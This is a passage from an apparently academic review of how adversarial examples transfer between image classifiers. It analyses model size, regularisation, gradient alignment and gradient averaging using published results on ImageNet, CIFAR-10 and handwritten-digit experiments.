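Target size had a more consistent effect than source size. Wu and colleagues' results allow twelve comparisons in which the same source attacks the smaller and the larger member of another model family. The larger member was harder to fool in all twelve, with both attacks, although one difference was only 0.1 points. In the twelve corresponding comparisons between sources, the smaller source fooled the target more often in seven, with each attack.

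These results are evidence against the idea that large targets are more vulnerable. Demontis and colleagues' linear theory predicts that more complex targets are more vulnerable, but by "complex" they mean weakly regularised, not large.

Across families, however, larger targets weren't always harder to fool. Adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-16 on 57.8% of pictures and ResNet-101 on 50.7%, even though VGG-16 has three times as many parameters as ResNet-101. The target's accuracy predicts the order better. For five of the six sources, the iterative attack's success rate on the four targets from other families falls steadily as the target's accuracy rises. Examples made on ResNet-18, for instance, fooled VGG-13 on 58.0% of pictures, VGG-16 on 51.7%, DenseNet-121 on 49.2% and DenseNet-161 on 35.8%. The exception is ResNet-101, whose examples fooled both DenseNets more often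 than they fooled either VGG. With FGSM, the order holds exactly for only three of the six sources.

Ordinary mistakes by the less accurate targets can't explain this pattern, because every network labelled all the test pictures correctly before the attack. But a less accurate network may have labelled some of them correctly by a smaller margin, so that a smaller change to the picture was enough to change the label. The pattern may not extend beyond research models, since the more accurate commercial services weren't always harder to fool.

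### Networks ten times as wide

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compared a simple ResNet on CIFAR-10 with one of the same depth whose layers were ten times as wide. It trained each network on ordinary images and also trained hardened versions using PGD, an iterative attack. It then attacked each kind of network with adversarial examples made on separately trained networks, including copies of the same design that started from different random weights, with a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels.

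The study concludes that "capacity decreases transferability". Its main evidence is that a simple hardened network was 60.2% accurate on FGSM examples from another simple hardened network, while a wide hardened network was 67.0% accurate on examples from another wide one. But the wide network was also more accurate before the attack, at 87.3% compared with 79.4%. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by 19.2 points for the simple network and 20.3 for the wide one, so by this measure transfer didn't decrease.

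The comparison also changes the source and target models at the same time, but the study's other results make it possible to separate their effects. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the target lost.

| Source | Target | Ordinary training, FGSM | Ordinary training, PGD | Hardened, FGSM | Hardened, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | 59.8 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
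| Wide | Simple | 65.1 | 91.3 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Simple | Wide | 60.3 | 84.3 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Wide | Wide | 73.9 | 95.2 | 20.3 | 23.1 |

With ordinary training, the wide network was the better source against both targets, by 5 to 14 points. Wu and colleagues found the opposite among ResNets of different depths, where smaller sources did better. The result doesn't support capacity matching either, because the wide source beat the simple one even when the target was simple. The wide network was also 2.5 points more accurate, so its advantage could come from either width or accuracy.

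The target's width made little difference when the source was simple. When the source was wide, the wide target lost more accuracy than the simple one, so a larger target isn't always harder to fool.

For hardened networks, a source of the same width as the target did 6 to 8 points more damage than one of a different width. This advantage could come from equal capacity or from a shared design, because a source of the same width also has exactly the same design as its target. Comparing different designs of equal capacity would separate the two explanations, and the ResNets and DenseNets roughly allow that comparison.

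The study also hardened networks with FGSM alone. When FGSM examples made on one of these simple networks were tested on another, the target's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 90.7%. The study attributes such results to overfitting, because FGSM produces a narrow set of patterns that a network can learn to recognise. These networks had little protection against PGD, and the wide source again produced more effective attacks. Its PGD examples reduced accuracy to 26.8% on the simple target and 0.0% on the wide one, compared with 40.3% and 51.7% for examples from the simple source.

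Another experiment on handwritten digits doubled the number of filters in both convolutional layers of the source and target models. Transferred examples were slightly less effective, but the larger source or the larger target could be responsible.

### Small sources against eight larger targets

The four ordinary source models in *Defense That Attacks* have between 3.5 and 8.1 million parameters. Most of the eight ordinary target models are far larger, with up to 119 million, though MobileNetV3-Large has only 5.5 million. The attack, MIG, averages gradients over versions of the picture that range from nearly black to full brightness. It could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, and the test used 2,000 ImageNet pictures.

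The study used one source per family, so it can't compare source sizes within a family. Across families, the damage didn't rise steadily with source size. EfficientNet-B0, with 5.3 million parameters, did the most damage, reducing the ordinary targets' average accuracy to 22.8%, compared with 28.5% for DenseNet-121, the largest of the four sources, and 40.0% for MobileNetV2, the smallest. These networks also differ in design and accuracy.

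The results are more informative about targets. The table's last column shows the share of the target's correct answers that the attack removed, averaged over the four ordinary sources. This share is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it.

| Target | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy before attack (%) | Correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
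| DenseNet-201 | 20.2 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 66.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 60.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 43.0 |
| ResNetRS-152 | 86.8 | 80.6 | 56.0 |
| NASNetLarge | 88.9 | 80.6 | 56.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 119.0 | 84.4 | 38.9 |

Larger targets were harder to fool, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between size and the share of correct answers lost. But the correlation with the target's accuracy was −0.92, and the larger of these eight models also tended to be more accurate, so the data can't separate the effects of size and accuracy.

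MobileNetV3-Large and ResNet-152 offer the closest comparison at equal accuracy. ResNet-152 has eleven times as many parameters and lost fewer correct answers on average. However, MobileNetV3 takes parts of its design from EfficientNet, which according to *Defense That Attacks* makes it more vulnerable to adversarial examples made with EfficientNet-B0. With DenseNet-121 as the source, ResNet-152's advantage disappears, as it lost 76.2% of its correct answers and MobileNetV3-Large lost 74.5%.

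Hardened versions of the same eight targets show almost no trend with size. Against the ordinary sources, they lost between 22% and 30% of their correct answers, and the rank correlation with size was −0.17. So even if size makes ordinary targets harder to fool, hardening may remove the effect.

A shared design can also outweigh a large difference in size. ViT-B/16 has fifteen times as many parameters as ViT-Tiny, yet adversarial examples from ViT-Tiny left it with 33.9% accuracy, compared with 43.9% to 60.4% for examples from the convolutional sources. Those sources are about as small as ViT-Tiny, so similarity in capacity does not explain ViT-Tiny's advantage.

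### Results from other kinds of network

Two studies outside image classification also compare models of different capacities. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) used networks with two, three and four layers that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. The attacker alters links in the graph, and the target model then trains on the altered version. They found that attacks worked best when the source model was small and the target was large, and they advise against deploying overly large models.

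Their measure makes this conclusion less certain. It compares each transferred attack with an attack made for the target itself:

(accuracy after the transferred attack − accuracy after the target's own attack) / accuracy after the target's own attack

A negative value means that the transferred attack did more damage than the target's own attack. Suppose that attacks made using a two-layer network leave every target at 60% accuracy, and attacks made using a four-layer network leave every target at 66%. The targets are equally vulnerable, but the measure gives −9% for a two-layer source against a four-layer target and +10% for the reverse, because the four-layer network's own attack is weaker. Stronger attacks from small sources could therefore produce the pattern even if large targets are no easier to fool.

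Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input, then altered three of the examples to force a particular wrong prediction. These attacks transferred well among small and medium-sized transformers but poorly from large ones to models of any other size. They also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their random seed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks transfer best between models of similar capacity. These results may not carry over to image classifiers, which the study did not test, or to attacks that only need to cause any mistake, which is easier than forcing a specific one.

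### Matching size or matching accuracy

Capacity matching fits Wu and colleagues' results for the ResNets and DenseNets. With the iterative attack, the better source from the other family was always the one closer in size to the target. The results for the VGGs don't fit. Both VGGs are three times as large as the largest of these sources, so if capacity matching held, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 would work better against them than the smaller ResNet and DenseNet, but the smaller ones did better against both. The digit networks don't fit either, since the smallest was the best source even against the largest, although that experiment used only FGSM.

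Matching the target's accuracy works better for the iterative attack. Each of the twelve comparisons between sources offers a choice between a smaller and a larger network from one family. Three simple rules for making that choice give these results:

| Rule for choosing the source | Correct choices with the iterative attack | Correct choices with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Always the smaller one | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
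| The one closer to the target in parameters | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| The one closer to the target in accuracy | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Wu and colleagues' separate experiment with a hundred small steps allows six such choices, between ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 or between VGG-13 and VGG-19. Following the accuracy rule gives the better source in five, and a source only one point behind in the sixth. Always choosing the smaller source is correct in two, because VGG-19 beat VGG-13 against all three outside targets.

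The accuracy rule might still be a coincidence. It comes from the same results it explains, and the second experiment reuses some of the same networks. Four of the twelve choices are between VGG-13 and VGG-16, whose success rates never differ by more than 1.5 points with the iterative attack. With FGSM, the rule does no better than always choosing the smaller source. Testing it on new families, with several training runs for each size, would show whether it holds more generally.

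Even if the best source model depends on the target's accuracy, an attacker has to know or guess that accuracy to make use of this. Otherwise, the averages over Wu and colleagues' targets are a better guide, and in those averages the iterative attack transfers better from the smaller ResNet and the smaller DenseNet.

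## Why would a more complex source model produce perturbations that transfer less?

Demontis and colleagues have a theory that might explain why perturbations from smaller source models sometimes transfer better. They work out how much a perturbation computed on the source raises the target's loss, and which properties of the two models this depends on. But their theory is about complexity, which they varied through regularisation without changing the size of each model.

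### From the source's gradient to the target's loss

Let ℓ be the target's loss and ℓ̂ the source's, and let g and ĝ be the gradients of these losses at the original picture x. If the attacker adds a small perturbation δ, the target's loss becomes approximately

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g

The dot product δ · g multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient and sums the results. This is called linearisation because it treats the loss near x as a straight slope.

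The attacker can't see g, so they choose the perturbation that would raise the source's loss the most:

maximise δ · ĝ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The best perturbation therefore uses the whole budget and points in the same direction as ĝ:

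δ̂ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Substituting this into the first formula gives the increase in the target's loss:

Δℓ ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

The increase in the target's loss is the budget ε times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the source's and target's gradients. Demontis and colleagues call this length the size of the input gradient, S, and the cosine the gradient alignment, R. A white-box attacker, who can see inside the target, would use the target's own gradient, which makes the cosine 1 and the increase εS. R is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase that a transfer attack achieves.

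The length of the source's gradient cancels out, so as long as the linearisation holds, the source's complexity can affect transfer only by changing the gradient's direction.

With a per-pixel budget, the best perturbation is ε · sign(ĝ), as in FGSM, and the largest possible increase becomes ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. In the three-pixel example near the beginning, the attack lowered the score of the classifier that kept answering "cat" by 0.2, a third of the 0.6 that a white-box attack would have achieved.

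A higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In their attacks, Demontis and colleagues use the loss −y · f(x), where the label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of the score f(x) is the classifier's answer. The target then makes a mistake when

ε · S · R > y · f(x)

The right-hand side is the margin by which the target classified the original picture correctly. S means little without this margin, because multiplying all the target's scores by ten would multiply both S and the margin by ten without changing the target's classifications.

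### An example with two pixels

Suppose the target's loss gradient is (2, 0), so the target uses only the first pixel. The budget is 0.1 and the margin is 0.15. Two source models rely on the first pixel too, but they have also learned to use the second, which happened to be correlated with the label in their training images. Strong regularisation has kept one source's reliance on the second pixel small, and its gradient is (1.2, 0.5). The other source is weakly regularised, and its gradient is (1.2, 1.6).

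| | Strongly regularised source | Weakly regularised source |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1.2, 0.5) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Perturbation | (0.092, 0.038) | (0.06, 0.08) |
| Increase in the source's own loss | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Alignment with the target | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Increase in the target's loss | 0.185 | 0.12 |

The attack raises the loss more on the weakly regularised source than on the strongly regularised one, but the weakly regularised source's perturbation uses most of its budget on a pixel that doesn't affect the target's output. Only the perturbation from the strongly regularised source exceeds the margin of 0.15 and fools the target.

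A target with gradient (3, 0) and the same margin would be easier to fool. Its S is 3 instead of 2, so both increases grow by half, to 0.28 and 0.18, and both attacks succeed.

### Variability of the source's loss

The third quantity in the theory, V, is the variance of the source's loss at a picture when the attacker trains the source again and again on different samples of the same kind of data:

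V(x, y) = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

E is the average over training sets. Demontis and colleagues link V to complexity because a weakly regularised model can fit the peculiarities of its training images, so its loss changes more from one training set to the next.

In the two-pixel example, suppose a second training set reverses the accidental pattern, so that the gradient becomes (1.2, −0.5) for the strongly regularised source and (1.2, −1.6) for the weakly regularised one. For a picture in which both pixels are 0.5, the second pixel then shifts the strongly regularised source's loss by 0.25 and the weakly regularised source's loss by 0.8, up or down depending on the training set. If the two training sets are equally likely, V is 0.06 for the strongly regularised source and 0.64 for the weakly regularised one. A perturbation made on one version of the strongly regularised source still raises the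 other version's loss, by 0.09, but one made on a version of the weakly regularised source lowers the other version's loss by 0.06.

V doesn't appear in the formula for Δℓ. Demontis and colleagues use local optima to explain how it affects transfer. Their attack climbs the source's loss in many steps, and on a bumpy loss it may stop at a small peak that exists only because of the source's training pictures. The target has no peak there, so its loss may barely rise. But local optima can't explain the largest effect of complexity in their experiments, which occurred in a linear classifier, because a linear classifier has no such peaks. The most likely explanation is that the direction of the gradient also changes with the training set, as in the two-pixel example.

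### Ten sources for handwritten digits

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten 8s and 9s, each with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the source on a separate 5,900, attacked 1,000 test images, and repeated the experiment ten times with new random splits.

They used five kinds of classifier as sources. Three are linear and minimise different losses in training: a support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression and a ridge classifier. The fourth, an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, classifies a picture by its similarity to training pictures, which gives it a curved decision boundary. The fifth is the neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained each kind twice, with weak regularisation for high complexity and strong regularisation for low complexity. In the SVMs and logistic regression,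 a higher C means weaker regularisation because it increases the penalty on training errors relative to the penalty on large weights. A higher α in the ridge classifier, or a higher weight decay in the network, means stronger regularisation.

The table shows the results for a budget of 2. The transfer rate is the average test error of twelve targets on a source's adversarial images, including the 1% to 3% of images that the targets misclassify even without the perturbation. The alignment is an average over the ten targets that have gradients. The other two are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

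| Source | Setting, weak and strong regularisation | Transfer rate, weak (%) | Transfer rate, strong (%) | Alignment, weak | Alignment, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100 and 0.01 | 22 | 69 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 and 1 | 31 | 51 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1 and 10 | 21 | 43 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| RBF SVM | C = 100 and 1 | 57 | 68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
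| Neural network | weight decay 0 and 0.01 | 56 | 66 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

In every pair, the less complex source transfers better. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain this, because Demontis and colleagues chose settings with similar test accuracies. Differences in distortion could explain the result in Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of linear classifiers, but not this one, because every attack had the same limit on distortion.

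The advantage of a less complex source depends on the perturbation budget. For the neural network, strong regularisation raised the transfer rate from 56% to 66% at a budget of 2, but only from 19% to 21% at a budget of 1 and from 94% to 95% at a budget of 5. The gap narrows at both ends because few attacks from any source succeed at the small budget and almost all succeed at the large one. Even at a budget of 1, the difference was significant for all five kinds of classifier (p < 0.01). With ten repetitions and the test used, a p-value that low requires the less complex source to transfer better in all ten.

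Ranking the ten sources by average alignment gives the same order as ranking them by transfer rate, although two of them are nearly tied. Demontis and colleagues also compared alignment with the ratio of the target's error under the transfer attack to its error under a white-box attack. This ratio should be close to R if the theory is right, and its Pearson correlation with alignment was 0.91. The correlation between alignment and the similarity of the perturbations computed on the source and on the target was higher, at 0.99, but it is weaker evidence for the theory because the attacks compute those perturbations from the gradients. For V they give a plot but no coefficient, and in the plot sources with more variable losses tend to transfer worse.

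They repeated the experiment with software that detects malicious Android apps, letting the attacker add up to 30 features to each app. Strong regularisation raised the transfer rate from 43% to 62% for the linear SVM, and from 58% to 62% for a neural network with 200 hidden neurons. With a limit of 10 features, the two networks did equally well, at 35%. Alignment also predicted success less closely, with a correlation of 0.69. (For attacks that corrupt a model's training data instead of its inputs, the best source was usually about as strongly regularised as the target.)

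### Shared and accidental parts of a gradient

The alignments between pairs of classifiers help explain why strong regularisation improves transfer. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs with the same settings but trained on different images have an alignment of only 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two strongly regularised ones.

Suppose that every gradient has one part that all SVMs share and another that depends on the training images, and that the second parts are orthogonal across classifiers. If the shared part makes up a fraction a of the length of one gradient and b of another, their alignment, the cosine between them, is a × b. For two classifiers of the same kind, this is a². The alignment of 0.14 between weakly regularised SVMs therefore gives a shared fraction of √0.14 = 0.37, and the alignment of 0.88 between strongly regularised ones gives √0.88 = 0.94. The predicted alignment for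 one of each is 0.37 × 0.94 = 0.35. Demontis and colleagues measured 0.32 with the strongly regularised SVM as the source and 0.35 the other way round. The same calculation predicts 0.72 for the neural networks, and both measured values are 0.68.

This simple model also explains why the best source isn't the one most like the target. At a budget of 2, adversarial images from one weakly regularised SVM fool another 27% of the time, while those from the strongly regularised SVM fool it 80% of the time. The accidental part of the source's gradient wastes some of the budget, so a source with less of it does better against every target.

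### Are complex targets easier to fool?

Demontis and colleagues also argue that a weakly regularised target tends to have larger input gradients, so the same perturbation raises its loss more. In their RBF SVM, for example, the average gradient size is 0.16 with weak regularisation and 0.08 with strong regularisation. The table gives the errors of the weakly and strongly regularised versions of each target, first under a white-box attack and then averaged over transfer attacks from all ten sources.

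| Target | White-box error, budget 1, weak / strong (%) | Transfer error, budget 1, weak / strong (%) | Transfer error, budget 2, weak / strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 / 19 | 18 / 9 | 56 / 40 |
| Logistic regression | 89 / 60 | 16 / 14 | 57 / 55 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 / 83 | 14 / 12 | 68 / 62 |
| RBF SVM | 17 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 31 / 27 |
| Neural network | 31 / 21 | 8 / 9 | 43 / 37 |

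In a white-box attack, the more complex target is always easier to fool. It is also easier to fool with transferred images at a budget of 2, but the differences are much smaller, and at a budget of 1 they disappear for the RBF SVM and the neural network. The evidence therefore supports the claims that perturbations from less complex sources transfer better and that more complex targets are easier to fool, though support for the second claim is weaker in transfer attacks.

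Weak regularisation lengthens the target's gradient, but part of the extra length is accidental and lies in directions that another model's gradient doesn't share. The weakly regularised linear SVM has an average alignment of 0.24 with the ten sources, compared with 0.61 for the strongly regularised one. In the two-pixel example, if the source's gradient points only along the first pixel, a target with gradient (2, 0) has an alignment of 1 with it, and a target with gradient (2, 1.5) has an alignment of 0.8. The second target's gradient is longer, 2.5 instead of 2, but by the formula the attack raises both targets' losses by 0.2.

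A complex target can even be harder to fool if the accidental part also makes its gradient point away from those of typical sources in the pixels that they share. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found this in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They varied training settings that act as regularisation, such as the learning rate, and attacked the resulting targets with images made on several sources at once. Lowering the learning rate, which makes a model's loss curve more sharply, made the targets up to 64% more robust to transfer attacks. Raising it made them up to 28% more robust to attacks that query the target itself. Zimmer and Karame explain that sources are typically smooth, so their gradients align better with those of smooth targets, whereas an attacker who queries the target can follow the target's own gradient.

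So complex targets are reliably easier to fool only when the attacker can follow the target's own gradient. In a transfer attack, they are easier to fool only if S grows faster than R shrinks.

### Complexity is not parameter count

In these experiments, size differs only between kinds of classifier, and the smaller kind shows no advantage as a source. A linear classifier for these digits has 785 parameters, and the neural network has about 42,000. The best source was a linear classifier, the strongly regularised SVM, but the four worst sources were also linear. Even the weakly regularised network produced adversarial examples that transferred better than those from either logistic regression.

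The theory extends from regularisation to size only if larger models have larger input gradients and more variable losses. Several studies suggest that they often don't. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) widened the layers of a convolutional network and found that its input gradients got smaller on every dataset. Weakening the regularisation makes them larger. The smaller gradients didn't protect the wider networks against the C&W attack, which doesn't follow the gradient of the ordinary loss, possibly because the ordinary loss's gradient shrinks as a network becomes more confident of the right answer, even if its scores are as sensitive to the pixels as before.

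The variance of a network's predictions across training sets, which is closely related to V, doesn't simply grow with size either. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) found that it can fall as fully connected networks become wider. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), Yang, Yu and colleagues found that it first rises and then falls as width increases. They trained ResNet-34s whose first layers had between 2 and 64 filters (16 is standard), with six copies of each width, each trained on half of CIFAR-10. They saw the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and losses.

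By contrast, variance increased with depth, though only by around 0.01, when Yang and colleagues compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 built from the same type of block. If this variance makes a source worse, deeper sources should transfer slightly worse, while very wide ones might transfer better. That would fit the earlier sections' findings that transfer declined among ever deeper digit networks and that a CIFAR-10 ResNet with layers ten times as wide was a successful source. It doesn't fit the DeiT transformers, which have equal depth but transfer worse when they are wider.

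Simpler deep networks aren't always better sources, even when the architecture is fixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* found one exception to its trend, a source with an intermediate setting, and attributes it to that source's greater robustness. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that training on strongly perturbed images produces smoother models but worse sources, and says this partly conflicts with Demontis and colleagues. The result is still compatible with the formula, because heavy regularisation can also make a source's gradient less similar to the target's. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found that simple sources don't necessarily help against commercial services either.

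### How far the straight slope reaches

The linearisation ignores the curvature of the target's loss. If σ is the largest curvature along the perturbation, the error is at most about σε²/2, which grows with the square of the budget ε, while Δℓ grows in proportion to ε. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* includes a similar curvature term in its bound on transfer. The error is zero for a linear classifier with the loss −y · f(x), and Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation also holds for larger perturbations when models are strongly regularised. The linearisation is therefore least reliable for complex models.

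The ImageNet experiments use much longer perturbations. If FGSM changes every value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 15 levels out of 255, the Euclidean length is

(15/255) × √150,528 ≈ 23

That is more than ten times the budget of 2 in the digit experiments, although the change per pixel is similar. If the gradients and curvatures were equal, the error from ignoring curvature could be eleven times as large relative to Δℓ. Deep ImageNet networks have quite different gradients and curvatures, so this is only a rough illustration.

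If the source model's loss were linear in the pixel values, FGSM and the iterative attack would produce the same picture and succeed equally often. Wu and colleagues found otherwise. FGSM succeeded on 33.8% of pictures when transferring from DenseNet-161 to ResNet-101, and the iterative attack on 54.6%. From VGG-13 to ResNet-18, FGSM succeeded on 35.5% and the iterative attack on 26.8%. These differences are too large for the gradient at the original picture to account for transfer at this perturbation size.

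Random forests are a more extreme case. At a budget of 1, the forests in the digit experiment misclassified between 43% and 54% of adversarial images, more than any other kind of target under transfer attacks. The formula predicts that a small perturbation has no effect on a decision tree, because the tree's output changes in jumps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to change the tree's output.

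Alignment is also very different on ImageNet. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different ImageNet models are almost at right angles, with cosines close to 0. By the formula, a transfer attack with a cosine of 0.05 would do a twentieth of the white-box damage. The attack can still succeed if the white-box attack needs less than a twentieth of the budget, so low alignment doesn't refute the theory. But the same study found that the models' decision boundaries line up well further from the picture along fixed directions. Models may therefore be more alike over the distance an attack covers than their gradients at the starting point suggest.

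### ResNet-18 against ResNet-101

If the larger network counts as the more complex one, the theory predicts that ResNet-101 should be the worse source in Wu and colleagues' experiment, because its gradient should have a larger accidental part. It should also be the easier target, because its gradient should be longer.

The prediction about sources is mostly right. The only exception among the four targets from other families is DenseNet-161, which the larger source, ResNet-101, fooled more often with the iterative attack but not with FGSM. The theory allows a larger source to transfer better to some targets, because alignment depends on the pair of models. But under linearisation the number of steps makes no difference, so the theory can't explain why ResNet-101 did better only with the iterative attack.

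The prediction about targets is wrong. FGSM images from the DenseNets and VGGs fooled ResNet-101 24.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.4% for ResNet-18. The gap could be due to a larger gradient in ResNet-18, a smaller margin or a difference in alignment with the sources, but none of these follows from its smaller size.

Attacks from ResNet-101 to ResNet-18 succeeded more often than the reverse, by 48.5% to 36.9% with FGSM and 57.2% to 43.4% with the iterative attack. Alignment is the same in both directions, so under the theory only the size of the target's gradient and its margin can explain the difference. ResNet-18 must therefore have a larger gradient or a smaller margin than ResNet-101.

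If ResNet-18 has the larger gradient, Demontis and colleagues' reasoning would make it the more complex of the two ResNets and so the worse source, but on average it is the better one. In all five of their pairs, the better source was also the harder target at a budget of 2. ResNet-18 is the better source but the easier target, so no ranking of the two ResNets by complexity fits the theory's predictions about both sources and targets. The formula might still fit, at least for FGSM, if ResNet-18's gradient aligns better with those of the other families and ResNet-18 has smaller margins. Wu and colleagues measured alignment only for other pairs of networks.

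## Is capacity itself the problem, or the noisy gradients that come with it?

ResNet-152 could be a weaker source than ResNet-34 because it has less in common with other models. Or it could have just as much in common with them, but small fluctuations in its loss send the attack in the wrong direction. An attacker can smooth out these fluctuations without retraining the network, so experiments can test how much of a deep network's disadvantage they cause.

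### Shattered gradients

Wu and colleagues borrow the term "shattered" from research on training deep networks to describe a gradient that changes erratically between almost identical pictures. They assume that the losses of two accurate models have similar overall shapes, so a direction in which the source is unstable over a long distance should also affect the target. But the gradient at a single picture also depends on local fluctuations, which the target doesn't share.

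Suppose the target's loss rises at a rate of 3 as one pixel gets brighter, with brightness x between 0 and 1. The source's loss has the same trend plus a ripple:

J(x) = 3x + 0.1 · sin(100x)

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.1, so it barely affects the source's predictions. But the gradient is 3 + 10 · cos(100x), which swings between −7 and 13. It is negative at about 40% of brightness values, and there FGSM darkens the pixel, which lowers the target's loss.

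Wu and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the picture many times and average the gradients:

G(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(f(x + ξᵢ), y)

Here m is the number of noisy copies, and each ξᵢ is a new set of random pixel changes drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The attack uses sign(G) instead of the sign of the plain gradient and is otherwise unchanged. In the example, averaging over enough copies with σ = 0.05 cancels the ripple almost completely. With only 20 copies, the averaged gradient still has the wrong sign about 3% of the time, compared with 40% for the plain gradient.

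Averaging gradients over nearby pictures removes only the errors that differ between those pictures. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging would do nothing for the weakly regularised linear models that were such poor sources in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments, even though their gradients pointed in a partly accidental direction.

On ImageNet, averaging did bring the source's gradient closer to the target's. Wu and colleagues measured this for attacks from VGG-13 to VGG-16 and from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, and the alignment rose steadily with the number of copies averaged. They also tested one photograph in more detail. Changing it along ResNet-34's averaged gradient easily fooled both ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, but changing it along what remained of the plain gradient after they removed the averaged part easily fooled only ResNet-34.

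### Do deeper sources gain more from averaging?

If noisy gradients are part of the reason adversarial examples from deep sources transfer less well, averaging the gradients should help deep sources more than shallow ones. Wu and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but they report results for both ResNet-34 and ResNet-152. Against VGG-19, the iterative attack with plain gradients succeeded on 49.1% of images when ResNet-34 was the source and 42.9% when ResNet-152 was. With averaged gradients, the rates were 74.5% and 72.6%, so the shallower network's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 1.9. Against DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 already led by 1.0 point with plain gradients (52.5% against 51.5%), and averaging widened its lead to 4.9 points (81.3% against 76.4%).

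They tested VGG-13 and VGG-19 in the same way and repeated everything with FGSM. The table shows the shallower source's lead in percentage points, with negative numbers where the deeper source did better.

| Sources compared | Target | Iterative, plain | Iterative, averaged | FGSM, plain | FGSM, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 | VGG-13 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
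| ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | −1.0 | −4.9 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| VGG-13 and VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | −2.5 | −6.6 | −3.5 | −9.1 |
| VGG-13 and VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | −2.4 | −8.1 | −2.7 | −12.0 |
| VGG-13 and VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | −3.0 | −8.3 | −5.1 | −10.4 |

ResNet-152, the deeper source, gained more from averaging in all twelve comparisons. This supports the idea that part of its disadvantage comes from noise in its gradient rather than from a lack of weaknesses shared with the target models.

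ResNet-34's lead over ResNet-152 might have shrunk simply because both attacks got stronger, since success rates near 100% leave little room for a gap. Comparing odds (successes divided by failures) reduces this problem. Against VGG-19, ResNet-34's odds of success were 1.28 times ResNet-152's with plain gradients, but only 1.10 times with averaged ones. The 100% limit also can't explain why ResNet-152 pulled further ahead against DenseNet-121, or why VGG-19's lead over VGG-13 grew at success rates of around 50%.

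The two iterative attacks differed in their steps as well as in averaging. To keep the number of gradients per picture at 100, Wu and colleagues gave the plain attack 100 steps of one brightness level each and the averaged attack five steps of five levels each, with 20 gradients per step. Some of the change could therefore come from the number of steps. The FGSM results don't have this problem, because both versions take a single step. They suggest that noise plays a smaller role in the ResNets, since ResNet-34 kept more than half of its lead against every target.

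That remaining lead could come from depth, or from noise that 20 copies didn't remove. Wu and colleagues also used σ = 15 brightness levels for every network here, although in another test the best value was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161, so a fixed σ may suit some sources better than others. The comparison again includes only one trained network of each depth.

Noise doesn't seem to explain why the VGGs, which have very many parameters, were such weak sources in these tests. Against ResNet-152, averaging raised the iterative attack's success rate from 16.7% to 41.6% with VGG-19 as the source and from 50.1% to 80.6% with DenseNet-121, so the gap between them grew from 33 points to 39. Against ResNet-34, the gap shrank from 32 points to 26.

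Averaging gradients barely helped LeNet. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate of FGSM examples against a DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0% when they were made on ResNet-20, but only from 28.7% to 29.0% when they were made on LeNet. LeNet's gradient may have little noise to remove, or the smoothed gradient may still point in a direction that has little effect on accurate networks. Either way, LeNet is small and inaccurate, and its poor transfer has a different cause from the part of ResNet-152's handicap that averaging removed.

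### Accuracy and curvature in one formula

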